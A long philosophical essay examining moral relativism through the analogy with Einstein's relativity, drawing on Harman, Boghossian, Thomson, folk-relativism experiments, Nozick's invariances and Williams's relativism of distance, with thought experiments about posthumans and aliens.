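Physicists accept that simultaneity is relative because they have evidence for Einstein's theory, but none of that evidence is about ethics. Park (2014), in *Cultural Relativism and the Theory of Relativity*, distinguishes using an analogy to justify a belief from using it to clarify the belief, and he claims only that the comparison with motion clarifies relativism. The relativist therefore needs a separate argument that does not rely on physics.

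Harman gives two arguments for this view. The first starts from moral diversity. Some societies have found slavery or caste systems morally satisfactory, while others find both grossly unjust. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), written with Judith Jarvis Thomson, Harman says that the most plausible explanation of this diversity makes it reasonable to infer that there is no single true morality, only many frameworks, none more correct than the others.

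*A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* argues that Harman documents moral diversity but never shows that his explanation of it is better than its rivals. In its example, John and Janice disagree about whether the number of people on Vancouver Island exactly a thousand years ago was odd or even. No surviving evidence could settle the matter, yet one of them is right. A relativist will say that moral disputes are different, because two people could know everything about slavery and still disagree. An absolutist would reply that one of them doesn't know that slavery is wrong, so the relativist can claim that they know everything only by assuming that there is no such moral fact to know.

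This seems right, but it only shows that disagreement alone can't settle the question. Park offers an argument that may be better. He says that absolute standards are an extra thing to believe in and don't explain anything about people's moral lives that culture doesn't already explain. Street's point that we can explain many of our values by natural selection without assuming they are true would support him. An absolutist has to reply that explaining behaviour isn't the only reason to believe in something.

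Harman's other argument, from 1978, is about reasons, and it matters more for radically different minds. He assumes that a moral demand applies to somebody only if she accepts it, or would accept it if she knew the non-moral facts, had thought things through, and were rational and mentally well. Accepting a demand means intending to act on it. Legal demands are different, since a speed limit applies even to a driver who has no reason to obey it.

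He then assumes that two people can accept different demands even when neither has any such fault and they share no deeper demand that would explain the difference. His examples are the Hopi, who according to Richard Brandt did not accept as strong a demand against hurting animals as middle-class Americans do, and professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. If both assumptions are true, people can be subject to different moral demands "all the way down".

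Cohen's question about why a fact matters is awkward for the relativist here. If a demand applies to one person and not to another, something must explain the difference, and the explanation seems to be a more basic principle that covers both people. Harman agrees that there may be such a principle, but he says that it needn't be a *moral* one. It might only be that people should be rational. A Kantian will reply that being rational commits people to some morality, so Harman has to deny that too.

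Harman used to test his students with a story about Martians who land on Earth, can't be hurt, don't care about humans, and have no reason at all not to harm us. He asked whether it would be wrong for them to harm us. Some students said no. Others said yes, then changed their minds when Harman reminded them that the Martians had no reason to hold back. But a student might instead say that she thought he meant no *selfish* reason, and that she can't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman takes this answer as a strong sign that she isn't a relativist. She would also resist his argument here, because she thinks the Martians can have a reason to spare us that doesn't come from their own psychology. If there are such reasons, his first assumption is false. He calls the case for that assumption strong but admits that he can't prove it.

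### Our condemnation and their approval

Suppose the backup society thinks that destroying someone's body is a minor offence, like scratching her car, as long as a clinic can restore her, while we think it is a serious wrong. On the relativist view, "that was seriously wrong" can be true relative to our framework and false relative to theirs, even if both sides know everything about backups, memory and what the victim lost. Asking who is right would then be like asking whether the flashes in the boxcar arrived together without saying for which observer.

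Harman himself wouldn't quite want us to say that the killer acted wrongly. In 1978 he held that judging an agent by a morality she doesn't accept is always a misuse of language. In an earlier article, "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he considers beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, but that we could still regard them as dreadful enemies and try to repel or even destroy them.

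His two arguments support different views. According to *appraiser relativism*, moral truth depends on the framework of whoever is judging, so we can truly say that a cruel posthuman does wrong, and she can truly deny it. According to *agent relativism*, it depends on the framework of the person who acts, so she may not be doing wrong, no matter who is judging. Moral diversity is at best evidence for appraiser relativism, and the argument from reasons supports only agent relativism. The comparison with physics fits appraiser relativism much better, since the platform observer can say when the flashes arrived without adopting the passenger's frame.

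Neither view requires tolerance. The philosopher Andrei Cornea objected to Park that if no culture is better than another, the victims of the Nazis had no basis for defending themselves. Park replies that they were entitled to fight back because their own culture was no worse than the Nazis'. He adds that "tolerate other cultures" is itself a moral rule that a culture may or may not have. An international court's verdict on Nazi war criminals is likewise right relative to non-Nazi cultures and wrong relative to the Nazis' own. People today could therefore be right by their own standards to try to prevent a future they find monstrous, and if that future came about anyway, its people might see them as villains and be right by different standards.

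The relativist can't say that the other side has missed something. For some people this will make no practical difference. A parent who wants to spare her descendants a life of torment probably doesn't first need to know that her view is objectively correct. But anyone who opposes such a future because she thinks it would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it would have to give up that reason.

Moral frameworks are also easy to create. Park discusses Louis Pojman's example of a serial killer who makes himself morally pure by gathering a small group who approve of what he does. Park grants that people can make any act moral by forming a culture that praises it, but adds that the killing stays wrong relative to everyone else's culture. Similarly, a car can have almost any speed, depending on which other car it is measured from. If people could copy themselves, the killer could quickly gain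 a million admirers. They wouldn't make the killing any less wrong relative to his victims' framework, but that framework has no higher standing than his, which is what Pojman found intolerable.

### Boghossian's reconstruction

Boghossian doubts that moral relativism is even coherent, and to test it he first works out what relativism about motion amounts to. He calls the result *replacement relativism*. In general form, relativism about some property P consists of five claims:

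- **A.** "x is P" means that x simply has the property P, and it is true only if x does.
- **B.** Nothing has or could have that property, so everyone who says "x is P" says something untrue.
- **C.** The nearest truths are relational ones, of the form "x is P relative to F".
- **D.** People who want to say something true should therefore stop saying "x is P" and say "x is P relative to F".
- **E.** There are certain limits on what F can be.

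For motion there are no limits under E, because no frame is more correct than another. The fewer the limits, the more extreme the relativism. For morality, P is being wrong and F is usually a moral code. The relativist should say only that it would be wrong relative to a particular code for Paul to steal Mark's car, not that it would be simply wrong.

Claim B contradicts Harman's kinder treatment of ordinary speakers. Harman thought it would be mean-spirited to say that our ancestors were massively wrong about motion. Boghossian answers that they could be wrong without being stupid. Our ancestors also said that the soul leaves the body at death. We could count this as true whenever somebody loses consciousness for good, but that would be absurd, because it isn't what they meant.

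A deeper problem arises when he asks what a moral code is. The natural answer is a set of general statements, such as "stealing is wrong". Saying that an act is "wrong relative to code M" then means that M implies the act is wrong. But a car thief can agree that some code implies this, just as an atheist can agree that the Bible forbids theft, so the new sentence no longer condemns anything. Adding "and I accept code M" turns the sentence into a report of what the speaker believes.

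It is also unclear how the relativist could go on believing her moral code. If "it would be wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car" is untrue because nothing is simply wrong, then "stealing is wrong" is untrue for the same reason. She has to live by a code while thinking that every part of it is false. She also has to say that "slavery is prohibited" and "slavery is permitted" are both false, although people normally assume that whatever isn't prohibited is permitted. This objection is perhaps less serious, because where there is no law, nothing is legally forbidden, but no law gives permission either. Saying that moral statements are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", rather than false doesn't help, because only a moral code could complete them, and the statements in the code would need completing too.

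Physics has none of these problems, because "the Earth moves relative to the Sun" replaces the old claim that the Earth simply moves, and doesn't contain it. "Stealing is wrong according to M" still contains the old claim that stealing is wrong, and means that M includes that claim.

A relativist could instead treat a moral code as a set of commands, such as "Don't steal!" Commands can't be false, which removes the worry about believing falsehoods. But Boghossian asks what would make these commands *moral*, rather than advice about health or good taste, and how a command could express that something is merely allowed. His most important objection is that if "stealing is wrong" just means "Don't steal!", then "it would be wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car" presumably means "Don't steal Mark's car, Paul!" The judgement would then make no claim about the world, so it couldn't be untrue, and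 the relativist would have no reason to replace it.

In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian illustrates the general point with witches. When people discovered that there were no witches, they stopped calling anyone a witch. Nobody proposed calling people witches "relative to the beliefs of Salem", which would only have described what Salem believed. Similarly, the Taliban and their fiercest opponents can all accept the sentence "It is wrong to educate girls according to the code of the Taliban", because it only describes the code. Boghossian concludes that this kind of relativism abolishes moral judgement while claiming to preserve it. Simultaneity, by contrast, can still be judged relative to a frame of reference, because a frame isn't somebody's opinion about simultaneity.

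Making moral truth depend on circumstances instead of codes wouldn't help the relativist. As with the doctor and the penicillin, one rule would still hold for everyone, and that rule would be an absolute moral truth of the kind she hoped to avoid. The only conclusion Boghossian draws directly is that anybody who makes moral judgements is committed to some absolute moral facts. This argument leaves open the possibility that there are no such facts and that people should stop making moral judgements.

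### Harman's replies and Thomson's case for objectivity

*Relativism, Truth, and Testing* answers other critics, but some of its replies also bear on Boghossian's objections. One of those critics, Stephen Stich, argued in a seminar note, *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, that on some theories of truth, calling a sentence true is just asserting it. Suppose Jack, a vegetarian, says that eating meat is wrong, Jill says that it isn't, and Harman calls both statements true. Harman then seems to be saying that eating meat both is and isn't wrong. He replies that calling a relative claim true isn't the same as asserting it. If Jill, on Saturn, says that Harman is moving, he can agree that she is right while sitting still in his chair.

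The other critic, Riva, asked why absolutists' moral judgements couldn't all be false, even if it would often be misleading to say so. Harman suggests that there may be two labels, one that never applies to an absolutist's judgements and one that applies whenever they are correct in relation to her own framework. The question is then which label we should call "true". This makes the dispute over Boghossian's claim B much less serious, since both sides could agree about what the world contains and which judgements fit which frameworks.

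The analogy with frames of reference doesn't answer the complaint that calling something "wrong according to M" doesn't condemn it. To answer that, the relativist needs Harman's account of what accepting a morality involves. If accepting a demand means intending to act on it, then a moral code consists of neither beliefs nor orders, and people can have one without believing anything false. Boghossian would point out that "This goes against demands that I intend to live by" is still a description, but the speaker can hardly be indifferent to it. Harman's account still leaves open Boghossian's question of what makes such demands moral, since many people also have firm intentions about nonmoral matters such as jogging.

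Accepting the account also changes moral disagreement. Harman says two relativists who argue about whether hurting animals is wrong presuppose that they share the relevant demands. If they find out they don't, they have to stop talking that way, because they have been talking past each other. Present people and posthumans might often talk past each other like this. They would still want incompatible things and might go to war over them, but their moral claims wouldn't contradict each other.

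Thomson's half of the 1996 book defends objectivity, which she understands as the thesis that people can find out that some moral sentences are true. This fairly modest claim doesn't require an answer to every dispute, so listing hard cases won't refute it. She starts from how ordinary facts bear on moral conclusions. If an act would cause somebody pain, that counts towards its being wrong, and people can find out whether it would. As Boghossian notes, she shares his complaint that a sentence about what some code implies is a poor substitute for a moral judgement.

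Thomson's thesis could be true even if most of our judgements about the far future are hopeless. We might be able to find out that torturing a posthuman for fun is wrong, but not whether she should be allowed to merge with her sister. Harman would ask for whom the pain counts, because he thinks it gives no reason to stop to a torturer who could never be brought to care. Thomson thinks it counts whether or not the torturer cares. This is the same disagreement they have about the Martians, and neither moral diversity nor the analogy with physics will settle it.

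### Would people say that a Pentar is mistaken?

Philosophers on both sides have often assumed that ordinary people are absolutists. Earlier experiments seemed to support this. In one by Shaun Nichols, about 78% of participants said that only one party to a disagreement about hitting people for no reason could be right. But Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that the results depended on who was disagreeing. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, people will say that one of them is wrong, but if one of the two is Australian, they'll say that both could be right.

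In the first of their six studies, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by at random. The students then imagined that a classmate thought the act was wrong and that somebody else thought it was permissible. For some students, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated the claim that at least one of the two judges must be wrong from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). A later study gave all three versions to each of 61 students at the College of Charleston.

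| Who thinks the act is permissible | Mean when each student saw one version | Mean when each student saw all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average the students thought that somebody had to be wrong when Sam was the judge and leaned towards thinking that nobody had to be wrong when the judge was a Pentar. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2 points. A repeat with 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern, but much weaker. The judge's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers there, compared with 16% in New York.

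Sarkissian and colleagues then tried to rule out three other explanations. The first was that the students were thinking about where the act took place. When 118 participants read about either American or Algerian wrongdoers, the wrongdoer's nationality made no overall difference, while the judge's identity still did. The second was that the students were relativists about everything. But when 88 students at Duke University compared a classmate's view with a Mamilon's, the mean was 3.3 for moral questions, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, and 5.5 for factual ones, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter. The third was that the students took "wrong" to mean only "unreasonable". In the last study, with 90 Duke students, the mean for "at least one of their beliefs must be incorrect" was 2.93 in moral cases and 4.67 in factual cases, but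 the mean for "at least one must not have good reason" was higher in moral cases (4.4) than in factual ones (3.0).

Later critics mostly question what the answers measure. Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, points out that a convinced cultural relativist would also say that one of two Americans must be wrong, because they share a culture. People would say the same about which side of the road to drive on, and nobody thinks that is an objective truth. So agreeing that somebody must be wrong isn't evidence of absolutism. Beebe thinks the questions do measure whether people believe that two opposed judgements can both be true. He thinks the best explanation of the results is that ordinary speakers treat "wrong" as varying with context, much as Dreier proposed. He also reports that Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe repeated the finding in 2018 with an extra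 question. Their participants were just as likely to say that two people disagreed when they came from different cultures as when they shared one, but less likely to say that one of them had to be wrong. This counts against Stevenson's objection, which assumes that two people who disagree can't both be right.

Bush and Moss (2020) are more sceptical. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, they argue that most participants don't interpret such questions as being about metaethics, or at least not in the way researchers intend, so the answers can't reliably show what people think about it. *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, a survey with a newer design, however, found that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. The old assumption that everybody is an absolutist looks doubtful on any of these readings. This weakens the argument that relativists are trying to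 overturn common sense, though it doesn't make relativism true, since widely held views can be wrong, as everybody's view of simultaneity once was.

There is little evidence about alien minds in particular. The studies that ruled out two other explanations, that the students were relativists about everything and that they read "wrong" as "unreasonable", used only the Mamilon, not the Pentars. A student who declined to say that a Pentar was mistaken may have thought its moral judgement was true relative to its own standards, or may have doubted that a creature devoted to pentagons was making a moral judgement at all. The Pentars also judged only what humans had done, so the students were never asked whether it would be wrong for a Pentar to kill a child.

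## What stays the same when the frame of reference changes

The two observers in the boxcar example disagree about when the flashes arrived, but they agree about much else. An *invariant* is a quantity or truth that stays the same under a stated set of changes, such as changes of frame. Special relativity contains several, and a universalist could hope to find moral invariants too, which would stay true whoever was judging and whatever kind of mind the judgement was about.

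### The spacetime interval

In LibreTexts' *Unity of Spacetime*, the physicists Edwin Taylor and John Archibald Wheeler start with two surveyors. One takes north from a compass and the other from the North Star, so they record different northward and eastward distances between the same two stakes. But if each squares both readings and adds the squares, they get the same total, because the distance between the stakes doesn't depend on anybody's choice of north. For two events, the rule is to subtract instead of adding:

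(interval)² = (time separation)² − (space separation)²

Times here are in seconds and distances in light-seconds.

The passenger measures the arrivals of the two flashes at the walls of the boxcar as 0 seconds and 1 light-second apart, so the squared interval is 0² − 1² = −1. The platform observer measures the arrivals as 0.75 seconds apart. In that observer's frame, one flash travelled 0.25 light-seconds backwards before it hit its wall and the other travelled 1 light-second forwards, so the arrivals are 1.25 light-seconds apart. The squared interval is again 0.75² − 1.25² = 0.5625 − 1.5625 = −1.

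This works for any two events and any steady speed. If t and x are the separations in the passenger's frame, and v is the train's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the separations in the platform's frame are

t′ = (t + vx) ÷ √(1 − v²) and x′ = (x + vt) ÷ √(1 − v²).

When we square both and subtract, the terms containing tx cancel, leaving (t² − x²)(1 − v²) ÷ (1 − v²), which equals t² − x².

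A negative result means that not even light could get from one event to the other, so neither could have caused the other. Observers can disagree about the order of such events without contradiction. When one event does cause another, as when a blow kills someone, every observer puts the cause first.

In 1910 the mathematician Felix Klein suggested calling Einstein's theory the "theory of invariants", but no physicist seems to have adopted the name, according to the Princeton University Press edition of Einstein's papers. In a 1921 letter in the same edition, Einstein complained that people had caused regrettable misunderstandings by replacing "reference systems" with "observers". A reference frame can be defined without an observer or anyone's opinions.

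### Nozick on objectivity

In his book *Invariances* (2001), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a general theory of objectivity in which a fact is objective if it is invariant under all admissible transformations, meaning all permitted changes of standpoint or description. Suppose the temperature rises from 10 degrees Celsius in the morning to 20 at noon, or from 50 to 68 in Fahrenheit. Noon is warmer on both scales, but the noon figure is double the morning one only in Celsius, so the doubling depends on the choice of scale.

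Colin McGinn, reviewing Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books, lists the ordinary marks of objectivity that Nozick hoped to explain through invariance. People can reach an objective fact by different routes, they can come to agree about it, and it doesn't depend on what they believe or want. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had already said that objectivity means invariance under the changes that preserve a system's structure. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) connects his remark with Nozick's book.

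Nozick is more tentative about ethics. According to the University of Vermont teaching notes *Nozick on the genealogy of ethics*, he thinks ethics arose because it helps people coordinate for mutual benefit, beyond what instinct achieves. Just as the truth of a factual belief explains why acting on it tends to succeed, some property of an ethical principle might explain why following it helps people cooperate. That property would be the ethical counterpart of truth. The relevant transformation is swapping one person for another. By the Golden Rule, an act is wrong for one person only if it would be wrong for any similar person in similar circumstances. Nozick thinks the parallels with factual belief give some grounds for hope that ethics is objective, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

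How the rule applies to radically different minds depends largely on what counts as "similar". The rule requires us to judge two humans alike, or two posthumans alike, but it doesn't cover exchanging a human for a posthuman. Nozick seems to have had a related doubt about truth in general. According to SensCritique's description of *Invariances*, truth is not socially relative among human beings, but "extraterrestrials are another matter". McGinn reports that Nozick rejected relativism about truth because of the "unity of humankind", and objects that a redwood would be taller than a blade of grass however much the speakers differed. McGinn is surely right about trees, but if ethical truth depends on what helps creatures cooperate, it could differ for creatures with different needs.

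Differences in what minds notice are less of a threat. Mary Midgley's *ETs and a search for wobbly truths* (Times Higher Education, 2002) discusses Nozick's example of visitors from Alpha Centauri who agree with us about an object's properties but find different ones important. She concludes that both sides can be right, but neither should claim to have the whole truth. If we noticed only what the victim in the backup society lost, and the visitors noticed only that she hadn't consented, we could both be right without relativism being true.

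### Who decides which changes are admissible?

Nozick's theory can't be used to decide whether a property is objective until somebody decides which transformations are admissible. He points out that turning a bottle round or moving it changes neither its shape nor its colour. McGinn replies that painting a bottle changes its colour but not its position. If painting is an admissible transformation, position counts as objective and colour doesn't, which is absurd, since anybody can check either. McGinn also accuses Nozick of confusing what is relative with what is subjective. The time between two events varies with the frame of reference, but it doesn't depend on anybody's mind.

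Suppes (2000) explains in *Invariance, Symmetry and Meaning* that invariance is always relative to a group of transformations and, more fundamentally, to a theory. In Euclid's geometry we can meaningfully compare the lengths of any two lines, but in affine geometry, which allows more kinds of stretching, we can do so only if the lines are parallel. If we allow every one-to-one rearrangement of the things in the world, only logical relations stay the same, such as each thing's being identical to itself.

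Ethics has the same problem. If we may only exchange one human for another, "humans matter more than anyone else" passes the test, but it fails if we may also exchange humans for posthumans. If we may change anything about what the judge cares about, perhaps no moral judgement passes. In the Mises Review, a reviewer of the book asks why rules that require aggression against strangers wouldn't also count as objective ethics. "Every group should rob outsiders" treats all groups alike, so it survives an exchange of groups. Nozick can exclude it by pointing out that robbery doesn't benefit both sides, but then he is relying on mutual benefit rather than invariance.

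Physicists can settle the matter with measurements. For example, the constant speed of light rules out the older rule that speeds add up. Suppes notes that one can also work backwards, deriving the translation rule from the invariance of *proper time*, the time recorded by a clock travelling with an object. Someone who already knew which moral judgements were invariant could likewise work out which changes to allow, but those judgements are what we are trying to find.

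### Pruss on moral laws

In a 2008 blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss asks whether basic moral laws should be the same in every frame of reference, in the physicist's sense. He suggests that a moral law that varies with the frame must follow from a more general law that doesn't, together with local conditions. In physics, for example, "dropped objects move towards the centre of the Earth" holds only near the Earth, and follows from a general law plus the large amount of matter beneath us.

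In Pruss's example, Georgina believes that working unowned land gives her ownership of the land and any minerals below it. But what counts as "below" depends on the frame of reference, so this can't be a basic moral law. If she has mineral rights, they probably come from human legislation. He thinks basic moral rules should use concepts that are the same in all frames, such as causation, intention and consent.

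Suppose a court sentences a posthuman to five years, which she spends on a prison ship that flies out and back at 0.8 of the speed of light. When she returns, the court's clock has advanced five years, but hers has advanced only three (5 × √(1 − 0.8²)). She has two more years to serve if the sentence is meant to take five years of her life, but none if it is meant to keep the public safe from her for five years. Every observer agrees about what both clocks show, so once the court explains what the sentence is for, whether she has served it doesn't depend on the frame of reference.

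Pruss's suggestion has the same form as Cohen's argument about facts and principles, and a framework relativist can resist it in the same way, by denying that the more general law has to be moral.

### Where the analogy with physics fails

Anyone who knows the passenger's measurements and the speed of the train can calculate the platform observer's measurements, and vice versa. Ethics has no such rule. We can't calculate the backup society's verdict on a killing from our own verdict and the distance between our moralities. We would have to ask them. Ethics does allow some calculations, as when the age of a backup helps determine how much a killing takes from the victim, but these work because a single principle covers both societies, and it is universalists, not relativists, who believe in such principles. Still, the lack of an exact rule doesn't refute relativism, since legality varies from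 country to country even though no formula converts French law into Japanese law.

Observers in different frames also don't disagree. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Lessons from Einstein on Ethics* (2005) point out that nobody would do research to find out whether the passenger on the train is really moving. Moral opponents, however, often think that one side is mistaken, which is why Stevenson's objection has force.

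Some relativists try to preserve the disagreement by making truth itself relative. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian gives the example of Dora, who says health care coverage ought to be universal, and Norma, who denies it. On this view, Dora accepts and Norma rejects the same claim, but it is true relative to Dora's standards and false relative to Norma's, so neither has made a mistake. Boghossian thinks this view faces a very difficult dilemma. It is at least puzzling why Dora would keep arguing with someone she admits has got nothing wrong.

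A relativist could plausibly say that moral opponents really disagree about what to do, but that is another difference from physics. The boxcar observers can each keep their own times and still arrange to meet, because they can convert one set of times into the other. But Dora and Norma live under one health care system, which can't both cover everyone and leave some people out. This difference matters less for societies that will never have to decide anything together.

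Finally, mass, which Harman also uses as an example of something relative, is a poor choice. Taylor and Wheeler define it as an invariant in LibreTexts' *Collide. Create. Annihilate. (Summary)*, by a formula that closely resembles the one for the interval:

(mass)² = (energy)² − (momentum)²

In units where the speed of light is 1, a particle of mass 8 at rest has energy 8 and no momentum. At 0.6 of the speed of light, its energy is 10 and its momentum is 6, but its mass is the square root of 10² − 6², which is still 8. Physicists who follow an older convention call the 10 its "relativistic mass", which does vary with the frame. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years, and the physicist Matt Strassler says that particle physicists never use it. But Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends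 the older concept, arguing that mass measures resistance to acceleration and that a particle's acceleration differs between frames.

This is mostly a dispute about a word, and Harman can still use motion and simultaneity as examples, since they really are relative. But it complicates his advice to treat "wrong" as Einstein treated "simultaneous". Most physicists eventually kept the word "mass" for the part that doesn't vary. If some moral truths turned out to be invariant, we could do the same with "wrong".

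### What the analogy can support

The comparison with physics makes relativism intelligible, but by itself it supports neither relativists nor universalists. In *Philosophical Significance of the Special Theory of Relativity*, the philosopher of physics John Norton reconstructs the popular argument that since physics has shown everything to be relative, right and wrong must be relative too. The premise is false, because only some physical quantities are relative, and the step from physics to ethics relies on little more than the shared word "relative". The mathematician Hermann Minkowski, who introduced the idea of spacetime, wanted to call Einstein's principle the "postulate of the absolute world". Norton wonders whether people would now be inferring that everything is absolute if that name had caught on.

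Norton draws a different lesson from Einstein, that we should not trust theories far outside the domains in which they were devised. Newton's mechanics still works for bridges and the Apollo missions, but it fails close to the speed of light. A universalist can be as cautious as a relativist about applying familiar moral rules to people with backups of their minds, because someone can believe that there is a single correct set of rules and still doubt how far to trust ours.

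### Is suffering bad for every kind of mind?

The badness of suffering is probably the best candidate for a moral invariant. Suppose that "suffering" means any experience that feels so bad to the one who has it that she wants it to stop. The judgement that suffering is bad then seems to survive many changes. It doesn't matter whether the sufferer is a human or an intelligent bee, or whether she runs on neurons or computer chips. How much she suffers can depend on the clock, but there is an obvious clock to use. If her mind runs at a hundredth of human speed, an hour of agony by the clinic's clock lasts 36 seconds for her, and it is her 36 seconds that count. (Comparing how intense suffering is in very different minds is a harder problem.)

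Some minds might be counterexamples. The members of some species might refuse any relief from grief because they think the dead deserve painful mourning. Their grief may still be bad in one respect, even if they are right that it is worth having. A being who wanted suffering for its own sake would be a more plausible counterexample, though we might doubt that what she felt was suffering.

Harman's Martians, who have no reason to spare us, are a greater threat. They could agree that burning a man is bad *for him*. That judgement is true in every frame of reference, much as "the train is moving relative to the track" is, but a Martian can accept it and keep burning the man. It would give the Martian a reason to stop only if everybody had a reason to prevent suffering, which Harman denies.

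A universalist can reply that the Martian is blind to a reason, and that his indifference is not a moral frame, just as a stopped clock is not a frame in which time stands still. But physicists can identify a stopped clock by comparing it with a working one beside it, moving at the same speed. A similar comparison can't show that the Martian is blind to a reason, because a second Martian would be just as indifferent, and the relativist would say that a human belongs to a different frame.

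## The view that distance removes the point of judging

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams suggests that other societies lie at varying distances from us, and that if one is far enough away, there is no point in calling its way of life good or bad. He accuses both relativists and universalists of mistakenly drawing a single line between our own group and everyone else, then disagreeing about whether our moral judgements apply beyond it.

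He rejects Harman's view that an act is wrong only relative to a moral framework. If "wrong" had always implicitly meant "wrong by our society's standards", people must have put that qualification into their language. But people who have never imagined another way of living have no use for it. Once they meet strangers who live differently, they have to go beyond their existing rules to decide what to think of them.

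### Real and notional confrontations

Williams uses "outlook" to mean a large body of beliefs and attitudes that a society lives by, rather than a single custom. Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* if each is a real option for some group of people. They are in *notional confrontation* if people know about both but at least one isn't a real option for them.

An outlook is a *real option* for a group if they already hold it or could adopt it. They must be able to live by it in their actual historical circumstances, without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. In "The Truth in Relativism" (1974), Williams also required that they could justify the change rationally, as Porto Macedo (2020) explains in *Is Bernard Williams’ Distance Relativism Really Defeated by Heidi Hurd’s Attack*.

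Williams's examples of closed options are the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. Someone today could buy a sword and study the samurai's code, but he would have no lord to serve and no neighbours who took his rank seriously. A group of enthusiasts would have the same problem, and re-enacting that life across an industrial society would require a vast illusion. Options can also be open in only one direction. Members of surviving traditional societies can take up some version of modern technological life, but modern people can't take up theirs, even if they want to. Williams thinks this is partly because modern people have learned to ask what justifies a social hierarchy, and going back would require someone to suppress that question.

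According to Williams's *relativism of distance*, words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to an outlook only in a real confrontation. Williams says only that we needn't judge the samurai's values, not that they were right for him. We can imagine ourselves as Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices, but Williams doubts that this would help our own moral thinking.

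Williams doesn't extend this view to science. Nobody today could live as a convinced believer in phlogiston, any more than as a samurai, but we can still say that the phlogiston theory is false, because it conflicts with much that we know. Nobody has refuted the samurai's way of life in that way, although Williams thinks we can reject the myths that past societies used to justify their hierarchies.

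### Judging the societies we deal with

A cruder kind of relativism says that we may never judge another society. Fricker, in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*, repeats Williams's summary of the argument for it: "right" means "right for a given society", which should be understood in terms of how that society functions, so it is wrong to judge another society's values. But the conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to people in every society, which is inconsistent with the premise that moral words are relative to a given society.

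The crude view is also useless in practice. In *Interlude*, a chapter of *Morality* (1972), Williams points out that other countries couldn't have worked out what to do about Nazi Germany from knowing how values help a society function. Nor could the government of Ghana work out from this how to treat what remains of traditional Ashanti society.

When people who would never sacrifice a human being meet people who do, they may not understand the ritual as its participants do, but they can see that somebody is deliberately killing a captive. Williams thinks this is enough to make their horror appropriate, though he says that whether they should blame anyone is another question. Cultures constantly mix and borrow from one another, so no practice is exempt from outsiders' judgements. He adds that in the modern world, all confrontations between living cultures are real.

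Williams makes some exceptions even for the distant past. We can call a long-dead individual brave or cruel, though often only by ignoring much of the society she lived in. The relativism of distance may not apply to justice at all, because past societies had their own ideas of justice and ours descend from them. By 1985 he no longer wanted to say without qualification that this kind of relativism is correct for ethical outlooks.

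### Must we be able to adopt an outlook to judge it?

Fricker argues that Williams's test doesn't separate the societies he wants to separate. A group of Western liberals could not sincerely adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, so by his definition the confrontation is notional, although the village exists today and he wants to allow us to judge it. The Victorians cause a similar problem, because hardly anyone now could honestly believe that women shouldn't vote, or feel ashamed of a bare ankle. If we can judge only the outlooks we could adopt, we can't judge the Victorians any more than the samurai, which Williams never suggested.

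To repair the view, Heysse (2010) argues in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* that confrontations between living cultures are real because their members have to share a shrinking planet, whether or not either side could adopt the other's outlook. This deals with the Yemeni village, but whether we could adopt an outlook no longer matters. It also rules out real confrontations with any past society, so it still gives no reason to judge the Victorians but not the samurai.

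Even after the repair, it is unclear why we shouldn't judge people we no longer have to deal with. Heysse reports that Jack Meiland and Susan Mendus asked why we should suspend judgement on a past way of life that we would have to judge if it had survived. If a society sacrificed captives three thousand years ago and another does so today, the victims suffer the same thing. The difference is that we might be able to save the captives who are alive. This makes it more useful to judge the living society, but it doesn't make it a mistake to judge the dead one, since people also condemn murderers who died yesterday.

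The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd attacks Williams with a different argument in *Moral Combat* (1999). She opposes *perspectivalism*, the view that people's moral duties depend on their roles, so that a judge could be right to punish a citizen who was right to break the law. She defends the principle that if it is right for one person to do something, it can't be right for another to stop her. Relativism would make this principle false, so Hurd has to refute relativism.

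Hurd first asks what it means to keep a "hold on reality" while adopting an opposed outlook. If reality depends on what one believes, anybody who adopts the opposite beliefs has lost her hold on it. If reality is objective, two contradictory outlooks can't both be right, and Hurd concludes that one of them isn't a real option for anybody. But people can adopt false beliefs and stay sane. Hurd therefore considers a psychological reading, on which an outlook is a real option only if it is close enough to our own for us to convert without serious disruption. She doubts that such an outlook could contradict ours on moral questions. Her own example of a moral question, whether abortion is moral, seems to count against this doubt, since people change their minds about it and carry on with their lives.

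She also asks how converting could be rational if each outlook has its own standards of rationality. Porto Macedo replies that Williams never thought of outlooks as isolated from one another. He compares them to Wittgenstein's thread, which holds together because many fibres overlap, though none runs its whole length. Presumably a convert could use the beliefs her old outlook shares with the new one to criticise her other beliefs.

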